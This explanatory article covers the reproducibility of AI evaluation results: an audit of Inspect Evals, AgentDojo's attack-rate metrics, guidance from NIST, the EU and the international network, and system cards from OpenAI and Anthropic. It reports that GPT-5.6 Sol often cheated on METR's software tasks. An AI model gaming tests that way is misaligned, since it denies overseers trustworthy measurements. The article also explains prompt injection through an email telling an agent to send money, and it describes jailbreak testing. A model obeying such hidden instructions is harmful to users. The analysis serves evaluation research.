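| Analysis of the models' transcripts | required | not required |
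| Report of scores from a trial run | required | optional |
| Review of the code | by a maintainer, usually with AI help | by automatic checks and Anthropic's Claude |
| Link to an exact version of the author's code | not applicable | required |

Claude checks that the task exists, its file sets up a dataset and a scorer, the description matches the code, and the code isn't malicious. None of these checks compares a score with a published one, so an evaluation could enter the register even if nobody had ever run it from start to finish. Inspect Evals plans to show users how well each listing follows its quality guidance, so they can decide what to trust.

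The link to an exact version helps with reruns, because two people who follow the register's instructions get the same code. They may still get different data. The project's background page says that authors must also pin the versions of any outside files their evaluation uses, but the user guide doesn't list this requirement.

The older evaluations are still in the package, and each of their tasks has a version such as 3-A. The number changes when an update could affect scores, and the letter changes when an update affects only how the task is called. Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* gives the example of MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions. In February 2026 it went from 3-A to 4-B within a week, partly because the maintainers raised a time limit to six minutes. If an evaluator ran GPT-4o on version 3 and GPT-5 on version 4, some of GPT-5's lead could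 come from the extra time. Inspect records the version in the log, so a reader with both logs can see that the versions differ.

A benchmark's name isn't enough to identify the code, even within Inspect. UK AISI's *Evals*, a catalogue of tests that run in Inspect, lists SWE-bench Verified twice, once from Inspect Evals and once from Inspect Harbor, a separate collection.

### 110 results that nobody could recompute

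Qin and Tong examined one commit, or saved version of the code, of Inspect Evals, which contained 129 evaluations that met their criteria. They left out AgentDojo because they had already audited it separately, and four others because they relied on files that could change at any time. For each of the remaining 124, they chose a question, usually which of several models did best, and looked for the records needed to answer it. They searched the collection's files, the benchmark's paper and documentation, and any data those linked to.

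They handled ten randomly chosen evaluations separately and could recompute a result for three of them. Of the other 114, they succeeded with 11 and had to stop with 103. These are the reasons for the 103 stops:

| First thing that was missing | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| A reliable link between the result and the code or data behind it | 47 |
| Outputs from several models on the same questions | 35 |
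| Records from the model that judged the answers | 9 |
| Something else, such as a rule for unfinished runs | 12 |

The first row includes cases where a page gives a score but readers can't tell which version of the code and data produced it. Qin and Tong checked for this before they looked for outputs, and they counted each evaluation only under the first problem they found. Some of the 47 may therefore lack outputs too, so the numbers in the table depend partly on the order of the checks.

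The seven failures in the random sample show more clearly what is missing in practice. MMIU, a test with 11,698 multiple-choice questions about sets of images, has a public dataset of about 25 gigabytes. The models' answers aren't public, although they would take up far less space. MMMU, another image test, has 847 multiple-choice questions and 53 open ones that a language model grades, but nobody published those grades. For AgentBench, the scorer runs scripts in the sandbox after the agent has finished, so checking an old score would require a copy of the sandbox or at least the output of those scripts.

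For the InterCode hacking challenges, the collection's page reports results for two models that finished all 78 tasks and one, from Google's Gemini family, that stopped after 42. Counting the other 36 tasks as failures could understate Gemini's ability, but leaving them out would mean comparing the models on different sets of tasks. Without results for each task, outsiders can't compare the three models on the 42 tasks they all attempted.

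### How bad is 14 out of 124?

Many of the 110 evaluations probably still run well, and the census doesn't show otherwise. Qin and Tong repeatedly found working tasks and scorers with no record of past results. A fresh run could be very useful, but it would produce new outputs, perhaps from a newer version of the model. If it gave 70% where the old page listed 75%, an outsider still wouldn't know whether the old score had followed from the old outputs.

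Calling all of these results past "claims" is also a problem. The page for FrontierScience, a test of expert science questions, shows only a demonstration with one model and 15 questions in each of two formats. Qin and Tong asked which system performs best on it. As far as their records show, nobody had claimed to know this from the demonstration, so the missing evidence isn't surprising. The same is true of BOLD, a test for biased text, whose page reports results for one model. A census limited to published comparisons might have had a higher success rate.

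On the other hand, some of the 14 successes are only partial. All three in the random sample rely on published tables of scores, not on the models' outputs. An outsider can use these tables to check an average or calculate a different one, but not to detect a scorer that rejected right answers because of their format, like the one that may have taken 6 points off the Singapore institute's GSM8K score. So the number of evaluations with enough evidence for a full replay could be well below 14.

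The paper is a preprint that covers one collection at one moment, and Qin and Tong say it isn't an estimate for AI evaluation in general. They made many judgement calls about what counted as sufficient evidence, with help from AI tools, mainly OpenAI's Codex. A second program confirmed their arithmetic, but it couldn't confirm their judgements or find a public file they had overlooked. They published the record for each evaluation, so the maintainers can correct any mistakes.

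Even with these reservations, the result is disappointing, because much of the missing information would have been easy to keep. In many cases, somebody probably had the right Inspect log on their computer and didn't publish it.

### Which model is easier to hijack?

Even when the records are available, outsiders may disagree about what they show. AgentDojo, the benchmark that Qin and Tong audited separately, tests whether attackers can take over an AI agent by hiding instructions in the material it reads. For instance, a user might ask the agent to summarise some emails, one of which contains an instruction to send money to the attacker. The benchmark records whether the agent did what the user wanted and whether it did what the attacker wanted.

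Qin and Tong calculated the attack success rate in five ways from the same recorded runs. In per cent, where lower is better:

| What the rate is based on | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attacks in the published version | 1.1 | 20.8 | 27.2 |
| All attacks with a recorded run | 1.1 | 14.1 | 27.2 |
| Average over the groups of tasks | 1.5 | 26.7 | 30.7 |
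| Only runs where the agent did the user's task | 1.3 | 32.0 | 19.7 |
| The group of tasks with the worst result | 3.8 | 66.7 | 57.1 |

Claude is clearly the safest in every row. Gemini is safer than GPT-4o-mini in the first three rows and less safe in the other two.

The first two rows differ because Gemini has more recorded runs than the other models. The percentages fit 131 successful attacks out of 629 runs in the first row and 134 out of 949 in the second. The 320 additional runs apparently included only three successful attacks, which lowered Gemini's rate by almost 7 points.

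The fourth row reverses the order because it leaves out every run in which the agent failed to do the user's task. Take some invented round numbers, with 100 attacks on each model:

| | Gemini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 20 | 27 |
| Attack success rate over all 100 runs | 20% | 27% |
| Runs where the agent did the user's task | 25 | 50 |
| Successful attacks among those runs | 8 | 10 |
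| Attack success rate over those runs | 32% | 20% |

More attacks succeed against GPT-4o-mini in total, but it also completes many more user tasks, so the denominator in its second rate is twice as large as Gemini's.

A company that wants to know how often attacks succeed needs the first rate. The second is narrower and measures how often the attacker also succeeds when the agent has done its job and everything looks fine. That could be useful to know, but it is a poor way to rank models on security, because it excludes runs in which an attack makes the agent send the money without dealing with the emails, which is arguably the worst outcome for the user.

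The reversal is therefore less dramatic than the paper's abstract suggests. The auditors call both readings "documented" in the abstract, but an appendix table lists the second as their own proposal, and they classify it as disputed. They exclude it from their main analysis, which uses only the first two rows of the table and always ranks Gemini above GPT-4o-mini.

A better example is TheAgentCompany, which tests agents on office work and was one of the three successes in the random sample. Its page has results on 34 tasks for Claude Haiku 4.5 in Inspect and for Claude Sonnet 4 in the original code. With partial credit, Haiku leads by 36% to 22%. If only fully completed tasks count, Sonnet leads by five tasks to four. The benchmark's own documentation supports both scoring methods, so here the reversal doesn't depend on a method the auditors invented. But Sonnet leads by only one task, and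 the two models ran in different code, so neither result is strong evidence of which model is better.

The choice of average can affect whether a port matches the original. BBEH is a reasoning benchmark with 4,520 questions in 23 tasks. Qin and Tong compared GPT-4o's published results with those from the Inspect version. GPT-4o answered 21.5% of the questions correctly in the Inspect version and 22.3% in the original. But the benchmark's official score uses a harmonic mean, which gives much more weight to low scores. If a model scores 2% on one task and 60% on another, the ordinary average is 31% and the harmonic mean is about 4%. Under the official method, GPT-4o scored 7.9% in the Inspect version and 6.0% in the original.

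So the port was either slightly worse than the original or slightly better. Both gaps are within five percentage points. But 7.9 is 31% higher than 6.0, so the port would fail a 5% check of relative differences. Abbas and colleagues don't specify whether they mean percentage points or relative differences.

Sometimes the documentation and the code don't match. The page for LiveBench, another general benchmark, describes averaging scores over subtasks and then over categories, but the code in the collection averages over individual questions within each category. The two methods gave different scores, although the same model came first either way. An outsider who followed the written description would fail to reproduce the code's score, even though the code worked as its programmer intended.

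Qin and Tong recommend listing which conclusions hold under every reasonable reading and which don't. For AgentDojo, "Claude is the hardest to hijack" would hold under all five readings, but the order of the other two models would not. Such a list is more informative than calling the whole result fragile. But somebody has to decide which readings are reasonable, and the conclusions that hold can depend heavily on that decision. In a comparison of three search programs, the same program came first under all five measures Qin and Tong had selected. When they tried all 25 measures the software could calculate, each of the three programs came first at least once.

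### Did GPT-5.6 Sol succeed or cheat?

METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 involved a much larger disagreement over scoring. METR gave the model more than 100 software tasks and wanted to estimate its time horizon. But Sol often cheated. METR (2026) says that it detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had evaluated in the same scaffold. R&D World gives the three estimates that METR got from the same set of runs:

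| How METR counts runs with cheating | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures (its standard rule) | about 11.3 hours |
| Not at all | about 71 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours |

For example, suppose a model makes six attempts at a task that would take a human expert 20 hours. It succeeds twice and fails once without cheating, and it cheats on the other three attempts. Its success rate is 33% (2/6) if cheating counts as failure, 83% (5/6) if it counts as success, and 67% (2/3) if METR drops the cheating runs. The time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds 50% of the time, so this task would pull the estimate below 20 hours under the first rule and push it above 20 hours under the other two.

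Dropping the runs also causes a problem, because a task has no data left if the model cheats in all six attempts. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR would have thrown away results from some of its most informative tasks. The confidence interval for the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours, or from two days of work to more than five years.

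METR's standard rule seems the most sensible of the three, since a model that finds a loophole hasn't shown it can do the work. But the 11.3-hour estimate could easily be too low, because Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly if the loopholes hadn't existed. It could also be too high if METR missed some cheating and counted it as success. METR said it didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

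METR published all three, so readers can see how much they depend on the rule. If it had published only the first, Sol would have looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer. To challenge METR's decision on a particular run, an outsider would need the transcript of that run and METR's reason for calling it cheating. These could be difficult to get, because OpenAI had given METR sensitive information, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve even METR's blog post.

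### What a release would need to contain

Qin and Tong propose that every published result should come with the evidence needed to recompute it. Put in practical terms, a release would contain:

- the exact claim, such as "Gemini resists more attacks than GPT-4o-mini on these 629 attempts"
- the versions of the code, the data and the models
- each model's output for each question, with an identifier for the question
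- for answers marked by a language model, the judge's name, prompt, settings and verdicts
- for agents, the output of the program that checked the work, or a copy of the final sandbox
- a list of runs that stopped early or that the evaluator excluded, with the reason
- the formula for the score, including what it divides by and how it averages over groups

An Inspect log already contains most of this. The main exception is the exact claim, because the person who ran the test may not know how others will use the score. The log also may not record why the evaluator excluded a run after reading it, or that there was a second reasonable way to calculate the average.

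Some claims can be checked with only part of the list. If a developer claims only that model A answered more multiple-choice questions correctly than model B, a table showing which questions each model got right is enough to recompute the result. Outsiders need the models' full outputs to check the scorer as well.

Evaluators have good reasons not to publish everything. Logs can leak test questions into training data, which is why Epoch AI keeps its GPQA logs behind a CAPTCHA. Logs from tests of dangerous hacking or biology skills might teach people those skills. In such cases the evaluator could publish only question identifiers and scores, and give the full logs to another institute that can keep them secret. The public could then recompute the average, and that institute could check whether the scorer had worked.

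Somebody would also have to store the logs where people can find them. In 2025, Abbas and colleagues suggested a shared database of trusted evaluation logs, mainly so that organisations would stop paying to rerun the same tests. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) proposes a common format and a community repository for evaluation results, which are currently published in incompatible formats on leaderboards, in papers and in blog posts. The Inspect Evals project has made a small start by asking people who find a fault in an evaluation to upload a log that demonstrates it, according to the UK AI Security Institute's page for release 0.30.0. This should make bugs easier to fix, but authors still aren't asked to give the register the logs behind the scores they report.

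Nobody knows yet how much difference better releases would make. Qin and Tong looked only at old results and don't estimate how many of the 110 failures a stricter release process would have prevented. They suggest testing this on new evaluations by registering each one and its main claim before the results are known, then comparing releases that include the full evidence with ordinary ones. The test would measure how many results outsiders can recompute, how long this takes, and whether it changes any decisions.

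## What developers disclose and what official guidance asks for

A developer that wants outsiders to be able to check its results can draw on published texts from NIST, the international network of government testing bodies and the EU, each of which covers part of what to record. None of the three texts gives the public a right to rerun a developer's safety tests, and two are not binding.

### Three texts and their legal force

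NIST released the first draft of AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. NIST describes the practices as voluntary and addresses them mainly to technical staff at AI developers, companies that deploy AI, and outside evaluators. The international network's July 2026 guidance still cites the first draft, so NIST had probably not published a final version by then.

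The draft follows the order of an evaluation, from choosing a benchmark to reporting the result, which is the stage that matters most to outsiders. According to the comment that Princeton researchers sent to NIST, the draft recommends that evaluators consider reporting results for each test item as well as totals, and it treats releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. The word "emerging" puts little pressure on developers, because one that publishes no transcripts can fairly say that hardly anybody does yet.

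Princeton's researchers want NIST's final version to require transcripts for judging the safety of agents. They had a language model check transcripts from τ-bench, the customer-service test, against rules such as verifying the customer's identity. The most common violation across all the models was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which the final accuracy scores would not have shown. NIST doesn't plan to publish the comments it received, so the public will learn what developers asked it to change only if the developers publish their own comments, as Princeton did.

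The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which now calls itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, published *Best Practice* in July 2026. The advice draws on its members' work, including the joint tests. The Network wrote it for outside evaluators, not developers, and it has no legal force. The Network asks evaluators to keep the full logs of the tested model and any judge model, the model version, the provider, the exact code version, the prompt templates and the scoring settings. It also asks them to label each log with the purpose of the run, so that nobody later mistakes a debugging run for the final one. Because the advice concerns what to keep, an evaluator can follow all of it and still publish only the score.

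The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice covers the most advanced models. According to the Network, Appendix 3 of that chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A test is internally valid if its result reflects what the evaluator meant to measure and not a fault in the set-up, and externally valid if the result carries over to real-world conditions.

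The Code is voluntary, but following it is one way to meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act, so Appendix 3 has more legal weight than the other two texts. However, signatories send their safety reports to the European Commission's AI Office, so a developer could convince the AI Office that a result is reproducible while everyone else has only the score.

The guidance also covers less than a system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model's tests and safeguards. The Network limits its advice largely to automated tests of capability. It leaves out tests of agents, tests of a model's behavioral tendencies, and attempts to break a model's safeguards, including automated tests of whether the model refuses harmful requests. These topics make up much of a system card. NIST's draft also concentrates on capabilities, although it notes that many of its practices apply to other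 properties, such as robustness.

It seems reasonable to hold safety tests to the same standard anyway, because a refusal rate depends on the prompts, the grader and the number of runs just as much as a science score does. But the Network gave no advice on refusal tests, so a developer that doesn't report these details for a refusal test hasn't ignored its guidance.

### Comparable scoring, adjustable prompts

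The Network distinguishes scoring from generation when considering whether every model should get the same prompt. Scoring should always be comparable, with the same criteria, rubric (a written marking guide) and grader for every model. Generation covers the prompt format and the settings under which the model answers. These may differ between models if the aim is to find out what each one can do, since a poorly suited prompt reveals little about what a model could do with a better one. The prompts and settings should stay fixed if the aim is to test whether a particular prompt works better for a particular model.

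By this rule, Google could use its elaborate prompting method to show what Gemini Ultra was capable of on MMLU, but the comparison with GPT-4 was a problem because GPT-4's score was obtained without the same method.

Scoring and generation are sometimes hard to separate. Epoch AI's scorer for GPQA Diamond accepts only "Answer:" followed by a letter. If an evaluator rewrites the prompt to suit a model and drops the instruction to use this format, right answers in other formats get zero, so the scoring has effectively changed too. The evaluator needs to keep the part of the prompt the scorer relies on or use a more flexible scorer for every model.

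Using the same grader for every model doesn't guarantee equal treatment either, because a judge model may consistently score one model's answers higher for their style. The Network therefore tells evaluators to check the grader for bias and to compare its grades with human judgements on a representative sample.

Fitting prompts to a model creates another problem. If an evaluator tries 40 prompts on the same questions and reports the best result, some of the gain will be luck. The Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Its remedy is to split the benchmark into three separate parts:

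- an exploratory set of perhaps two to five items, for trying things out by hand
- a tuning set, typically 70 to 80% of the items, for adjusting prompts and settings
- an evaluation set, typically 20 to 30%, which the evaluator doesn't look at until the tuning is finished

This is good practice, but it is expensive on a small benchmark. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a quarter of them is about 50. For a model that scores 78.8%, the standard error on all 198 questions is 2.9 points by Miller's formula. On 50 questions it is

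$$\sqrt{\frac{0.788 \times 0.212}{50}} \approx 5.8 \text{ points}$$

Splitting the benchmark removes a bias of unknown size but doubles the chance error. The Network describes its percentages as a rule of thumb and says that the absolute number of items matters more, so an evaluator with a small benchmark could tune on fewer questions. Outsiders rerunning the test need the list of questions in each part. Without it, they might compare their score on all 198 questions with a published score on 50.

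The Network also wants a record of every configuration that the evaluator tried and discarded, with the reasons. Developers would probably find this the most awkward item to publish, but it would show how much they tuned each model, which the final settings don't. Without it, a company that tried 40 prompts for its own model and one for a rival's could publish both final prompts in full, and the comparison would still look fair.

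The Network recommends using the exploratory set to check that results are broadly in line with the developer's own scores, so as to catch a provider that serves a damaged copy of a model. A useful check needs far more questions than the five in that set. A model that normally gets 80% of such questions right will get three or fewer out of five about 26% of the time. If the provider's copy has fallen to 60%, it will still get at least four right about a third of the time.

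An evaluator who investigates low scores until they match the developer's, but accepts matching or high scores straight away, will tend to confirm whatever the developer published. The Network recommends investigating any large discrepancy, which should include suspiciously high scores.

### The checklist applied to GPT-6 Astra

The three texts and the gaps that caused trouble in earlier reruns suggest ten items that a published result should cover. The table checks two automated tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for these items.

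The static jailbreak test is a fixed set of prompts designed to make a model help with biological, violent or hacking-related harm. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets round a model's training to refuse. OpenAI had other AI models write the prompts. Production Benchmarks is a set of conversations modelled on difficult cases from real use, and it measures how often the model's response complies with OpenAI's safety policies. "Not stated" means OpenAI's description of the test omits the item.

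| Item | Static jailbreak test | Production Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and provider | GPT-6 Astra, without a version identifier | The same; older models in their latest versions |
| Benchmark and code version | A fixed set, without a version number | No version number; OpenAI notes that its datasets change |
| Prompts | Described but not shown | Described but not shown |
| Scaffold and tools | Not stated | Not stated |
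| Token and time limits | Not stated | Not stated |
| Number of runs | Not stated | Not stated |
| Error margins | 95% confidence intervals | A remark that results vary somewhat |
| Grader | Not stated | Graders mentioned but not identified |
| Safeguards on or off | Production safeguards off | System-level safeguards off |
| Logs kept | Not stated | Not stated |

Neither description names the software that ran the test, so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI used a public framework or its own code. The safeguards are the only item that both descriptions cover fully. This item is important because safeguards can change the result. If a model on its own refuses 90 of 100 attacks and a separate filter blocks 8 of the remaining 10, someone who tests the public product will find that 98 attacks fail, and may conclude that OpenAI's 90% was too low.

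The confidence intervals for the jailbreak test are useful too, even to a reader who doesn't know the number of prompts. If *p* is the refusal rate and *w* is half the width of the interval, the number of prompts is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{w^2}$$

For example, a hypothetical refusal rate of 95% with an interval from 93% to 97% would imply about 460 prompts. This estimate assumes the prompts are independent, which they may not be if one attacker model wrote many similar ones. The method also works badly for rates very close to 100%.

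OpenAI discloses that the attacker models were instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models, a detail that isn't on the checklist but arguably matters more. Because of this, the earlier GPT models do worse on these prompts than Astra does. OpenAI says this is expected, but it is also a reason to be careful with the comparison.

Suppose 10% of attacks succeed against each of two models, and an attack that works on one is no more likely than any other to work on the second. If a tester tries 1,000 attacks on the older model and keeps the 100 that work, the older model will refuse almost none of those prompts, while the newer one will refuse about 90%. The newer model will look much more robust even though it isn't, and a rerun with the same prompts would reproduce that result. Real models share many weaknesses, and OpenAI doesn't say that it kept only the successful attacks, so the effect of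 any such selection on its results is probably much smaller.

Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. This helps show that Astra didn't just learn one attacker's habits, but Astra still has an advantage over the models the attackers were targeting. Production Benchmarks has a similar bias, because OpenAI built it around cases that its existing models didn't handle well.

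A second jailbreak test in the same card largely avoids this problem. Its attacker talks to the model over several turns and adjusts its strategy to the answers, so each model faces attacks tailored to it. This should make comparisons between models fairer, but the test is harder to rerun because the attacks change every time, and an outsider would need the attacker itself rather than just a list of prompts.

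The outsider would also need to know how many attempts the attacker gets, because OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it stays safe in all of them. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of working, the model would stay safe through 10 attempts about 90% of the time and through 100 attempts only 37% of the time. OpenAI rightly plots the result against the number of attempts.

The unit of scoring also matters in the card's section on prompt injection, where attackers hide instructions in the material that an agent reads. OpenAI reports that the defence's success rate, averaged per query to the model, rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. If an agent handles 20 independent queries, the chance that it resists them all is 0.9979²⁰, or about 96%. A tester who scored whole tasks instead of queries could therefore get a lower figure from the same logs.

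Neither description in the table gives the reasoning effort. OpenAI did state a general rule for another release, the August 2026 update to GPT-5.6. It ran safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting it deploys, because most usage happens there, and capability tests at the maximum setting to find the upper limit. Stating the rule spares outsiders much of the guesswork. It is not clear that the lowest setting is the right choice for safety tests. It gives a good estimate of what ordinary users experience, but a person who wants harmful help can choose a higher setting, where the model may behave differently. Running safety tests at both settings would cover both cases.

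### Comparing one card with the next

OpenAI warns against comparing figures from successive system cards to judge whether models are getting safer. It says that scores in earlier cards generally aren't directly comparable with new ones because its policies, graders and datasets change over time. Instead, it puts scores for older models in the same table as Astra's.

The Network would approve of applying one set of scoring rules to every model, but OpenAI tests the latest versions of its older models, which can differ from the versions it tested at launch. If GPT-5.6 Sol scored 80% in its own card and 85% in Astra's (again, invented figures), the cause could be a change to the model, the grader or the questions. An outsider can't tell which without knowing the version of each used in both tests.

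The card also changes after publication. OpenAI published it on 3 September 2026 and had updated it on three dates by the end of the month. On 22 September it corrected Astra's HealthBench scores because of a misconfiguration, which it didn't describe in the change log. Anyone who tried to reproduce the original scores in the 19 days before the correction was comparing their results with incorrect figures.

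On the same day, OpenAI noted that it had updated some of its alignment tests, which check whether the model stays within the limits people set for it. The system card's main text keeps Astra's results on the old versions, and an appendix gives results on the new ones. This is sensible because readers can see both. But "Astra's score in the system card" can now refer to two different numbers, so anyone who quotes it should give the test version and date.

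OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. Its table of contents separates the tests that OpenAI used to decide whether the model had reached a risk level from "additional informational assessments". An institute with a limited budget can use this distinction to see which results the company's decision depended on, and so which are most worth rerunning.

Knowing what score would have changed the decision would help even more. Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's system card for a later pair of models, that nobody knows what result would have triggered Anthropic's next threshold for biological risk. The card includes graders' estimates of how long it would take to reproduce expert teams' work without the model: 15 working days for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. An outsider who confirmed the 15-day estimate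 would still not know whether 20 days would have triggered the threshold.

The Network's glossary recommends preregistration, which means setting the objectives and methods before testing begins. If developers also committed to a decision threshold in advance, outsiders could use a reproduced score to check whether the decision was consistent with that threshold.

### What Anthropic discloses about Claude Opus 5.5

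The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 specifies the set-up of its agent safety tests more precisely than OpenAI's two descriptions do. Anthropic ran the model in Claude Code and in computer-use settings, without the additional safeguards it uses in production. Of the models Anthropic evaluated, Opus 5.5 helped most often with harmless security tasks and dual-use ones (which have both legitimate and harmful uses), but it also refused malicious requests least often.

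Anthropic is unlikely to have exaggerated the second half of that result, because it is unflattering. The result also shows why outsiders need more than one number from a safety test. The model would look more useful if a report gave only the first half, and more dangerous if it gave only the second. Both changes could come from one shift in how readily the model complies with requests for security work.

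Claude Code is a public product that Inspect can run, so an outside team could approximate Anthropic's scaffold with little effort, though it would still need the tasks and the version of Claude Code that Anthropic used. The safeguards are a bigger obstacle, because a team with an ordinary access key gets the production model with the extra safeguards in place. If that model refuses more malicious requests than Anthropic reports, the safeguards are the most likely explanation, and the rerun neither confirms nor contradicts the published result.

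Another test in the same card measures how well a model can plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. Anthropic ran it on a "helpful-only" variant of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training. This is the right choice for measuring ability, because the normal model might refuse and appear incapable. But releasing such a variant to the public would be irresponsible, so outsiders can't rerun the test even if they have the code, the prompts and the grader.

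### Reasons for keeping things back

Developers have legitimate reasons not to publish everything on the checklist. The most common are that published tasks leak into training data, some material is dangerous, some is a trade secret, and some models aren't available to the public. These reasons apply to different items, and developers could often disclose the rest.

If OpenAI published its jailbreak prompts, any developer could train a model to refuse exactly those prompts. The model's score would rise, but it might be no more resistant to other jailbreaks. OpenAI made an effort to keep half the prompts separate from its training data, and publication would make that separation difficult to maintain. OpenAI could still publish the number of runs, the token limit, the reasoning effort and the name of the grader without revealing any of the prompts.

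The conversations in Production Benchmarks are representative of examples from real use, some of which are very private. If the test conversations stay close to the originals, publishing them could also compromise users' privacy.

The case for keeping dangerous test content secret is strong. A prompt that drew harmful answers from last year's model may still work on a model that people use today, and publishing the answers could do more harm than publishing the prompts. A developer could still publish a few harmless examples and the number of prompts in each category, to give readers some idea of what the test involves.

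Trade secrecy is the easiest reason to apply too broadly. A competitor would probably gain little from learning that OpenAI ran a test five times or used a particular grader. Secrecy is easier to justify for a scaffold that took a team months to build, or for GPT-Red, the automated attacker that OpenAI uses to train its models as well as to test them.

Outsiders can't access a helpful-only variant, a model with its filters switched off, or a version that existed only before launch, so they can't test these models even if the developer describes them in full.

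### Partial remedies

The easiest remedy is for developers to publish the settings without the tasks. Of the ten items on the checklist, only the prompts and the logs necessarily contain test material. The rest would fit on half a page, though a developer might have to leave out parts of a grader's instructions if they describe dangerous answers. Outsiders couldn't rerun the test from the settings alone, but they could see whether two published scores are comparable and build a similar test with the same limits and number of runs.

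With a common framework, disclosing evaluation settings takes very little work. A developer that uses Inspect could extract most of the settings from its logs automatically and leave out the questions and answers. A developer with its own software has to collect the same information by hand, and its names for the settings may not match anybody else's.

Developers can go further by sharing the code and logs in confidence with an institute. The institute can then do a replay and look for answers the grader marked wrongly. This works even if the model is too dangerous to release, because the logs already contain its answers. Sharing in confidence also deals with most worries about leaks, if the institute protects the material as well as the developer does.

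A shared framework also makes the developer's logs easier to examine. If the developer and the institute both use Inspect, the institute can open the logs in its existing viewer and search them with tools it has already validated. Otherwise somebody has to write a converter, and a mistake in the converter could look like a mistake in the developer's scoring.

The public then has to rely on what the institute says. Readers would learn little from "We reviewed the evaluation" and much more from "We recomputed the score from all the recorded answers and disagreed with the grader on 3% of a random sample", which reveals nothing dangerous. The two sides should agree before the review that the institute may publish its finding, whatever it is. METR needed OpenAI's approval for its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, and readers can't know what an organisation in that position would have written without needing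 approval.

A developer that wants to keep its scaffold secret can let an institute run it without handing over the code. Because Inspect's solvers and scorers are separate, the institute could use its own tasks and scorer, and have Inspect send each task to a scaffold on the developer's servers. This would be a reasonable test of whether the scaffold's high score carries over to new tasks. The developer would see the institute's tasks, though, so the institute couldn't safely reuse them. The institute also couldn't tell whether the scaffold had made three attempts at a task and sent back the best one, unless the developer supplied the full record.

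NIST handles leaked tasks differently, by keeping the test data from the people who submit models. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a voluntary programme called AITE, in which NIST tests models on blind data. Any model that meets the programme's interface and evaluation criteria can take part. Since NIST applies its own tests, the results should be easier to compare than scores developers measured in their own ways.

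The programme is starting with a limited number of models and tasks, and NIST has cautioned against reading too much into early results. Blind tests also can't confirm a score that a developer has published on its own benchmark. If a model gets 95% on the developer's jailbreak test and 80% on a government one, the developer's score may still be correct, because the government test may be harder.

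### Access that no framework can supply

The software in these remedies can't give an institute a model that the developer hasn't agreed to share, but developers sometimes do agree. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes tests of the model's biological knowledge with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off, which ordinary users can't do. OpenAI's table of contents for the Astra card lists sections on outside tests by the UK's AISI and Apollo Research. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design among the model's pre-release evaluators.

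This is valuable, but it isn't necessarily reproduction. SecureBio ran its own biology benchmarks. If its results suggest that the model is as capable as OpenAI claims, they support OpenAI's conclusion without checking any of OpenAI's scores. They may be better evidence about the risk, because a separate test doesn't share the faults of the original. However, somebody would need to rerun OpenAI's own tests to find out whether they are reliable.

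An institute that wanted to reproduce a developer's results would need the same model, with the same safeguards switched off, for long enough to complete several runs. The security measures around powerful models may make this harder to arrange. After deciding that Astra might reach OpenAI's highest level of hacking capability, the company encrypted the stored copies of the model, tightened access to them and extended its monitoring to all internal work in which the model uses tools. It paused internal work that didn't comply. An outside institute would presumably have to meet similar conditions, or run its tests on OpenAI's systems under OpenAI's supervision. The precautions are justified, but they make the institute more dependent on the company it is checking.

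Even with privileged access, the institute may not test the model that people will use. SecureBio tested what it calls a "representative launch candidate". Mowshowitz reports that METR had an early version of the model behind Claude Mythos 5.2, and that this version was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Testing the stronger version is more useful for warning about what Anthropic has in-house, but it is the wrong model for checking a score in the system card, because a mismatch between METR's result and Anthropic's would not show that either had made a mistake. Anthropic could avoid this confusion by giving each version a permanent identifier, stating which version produced each score, and keeping that version available to the institute after the launch.
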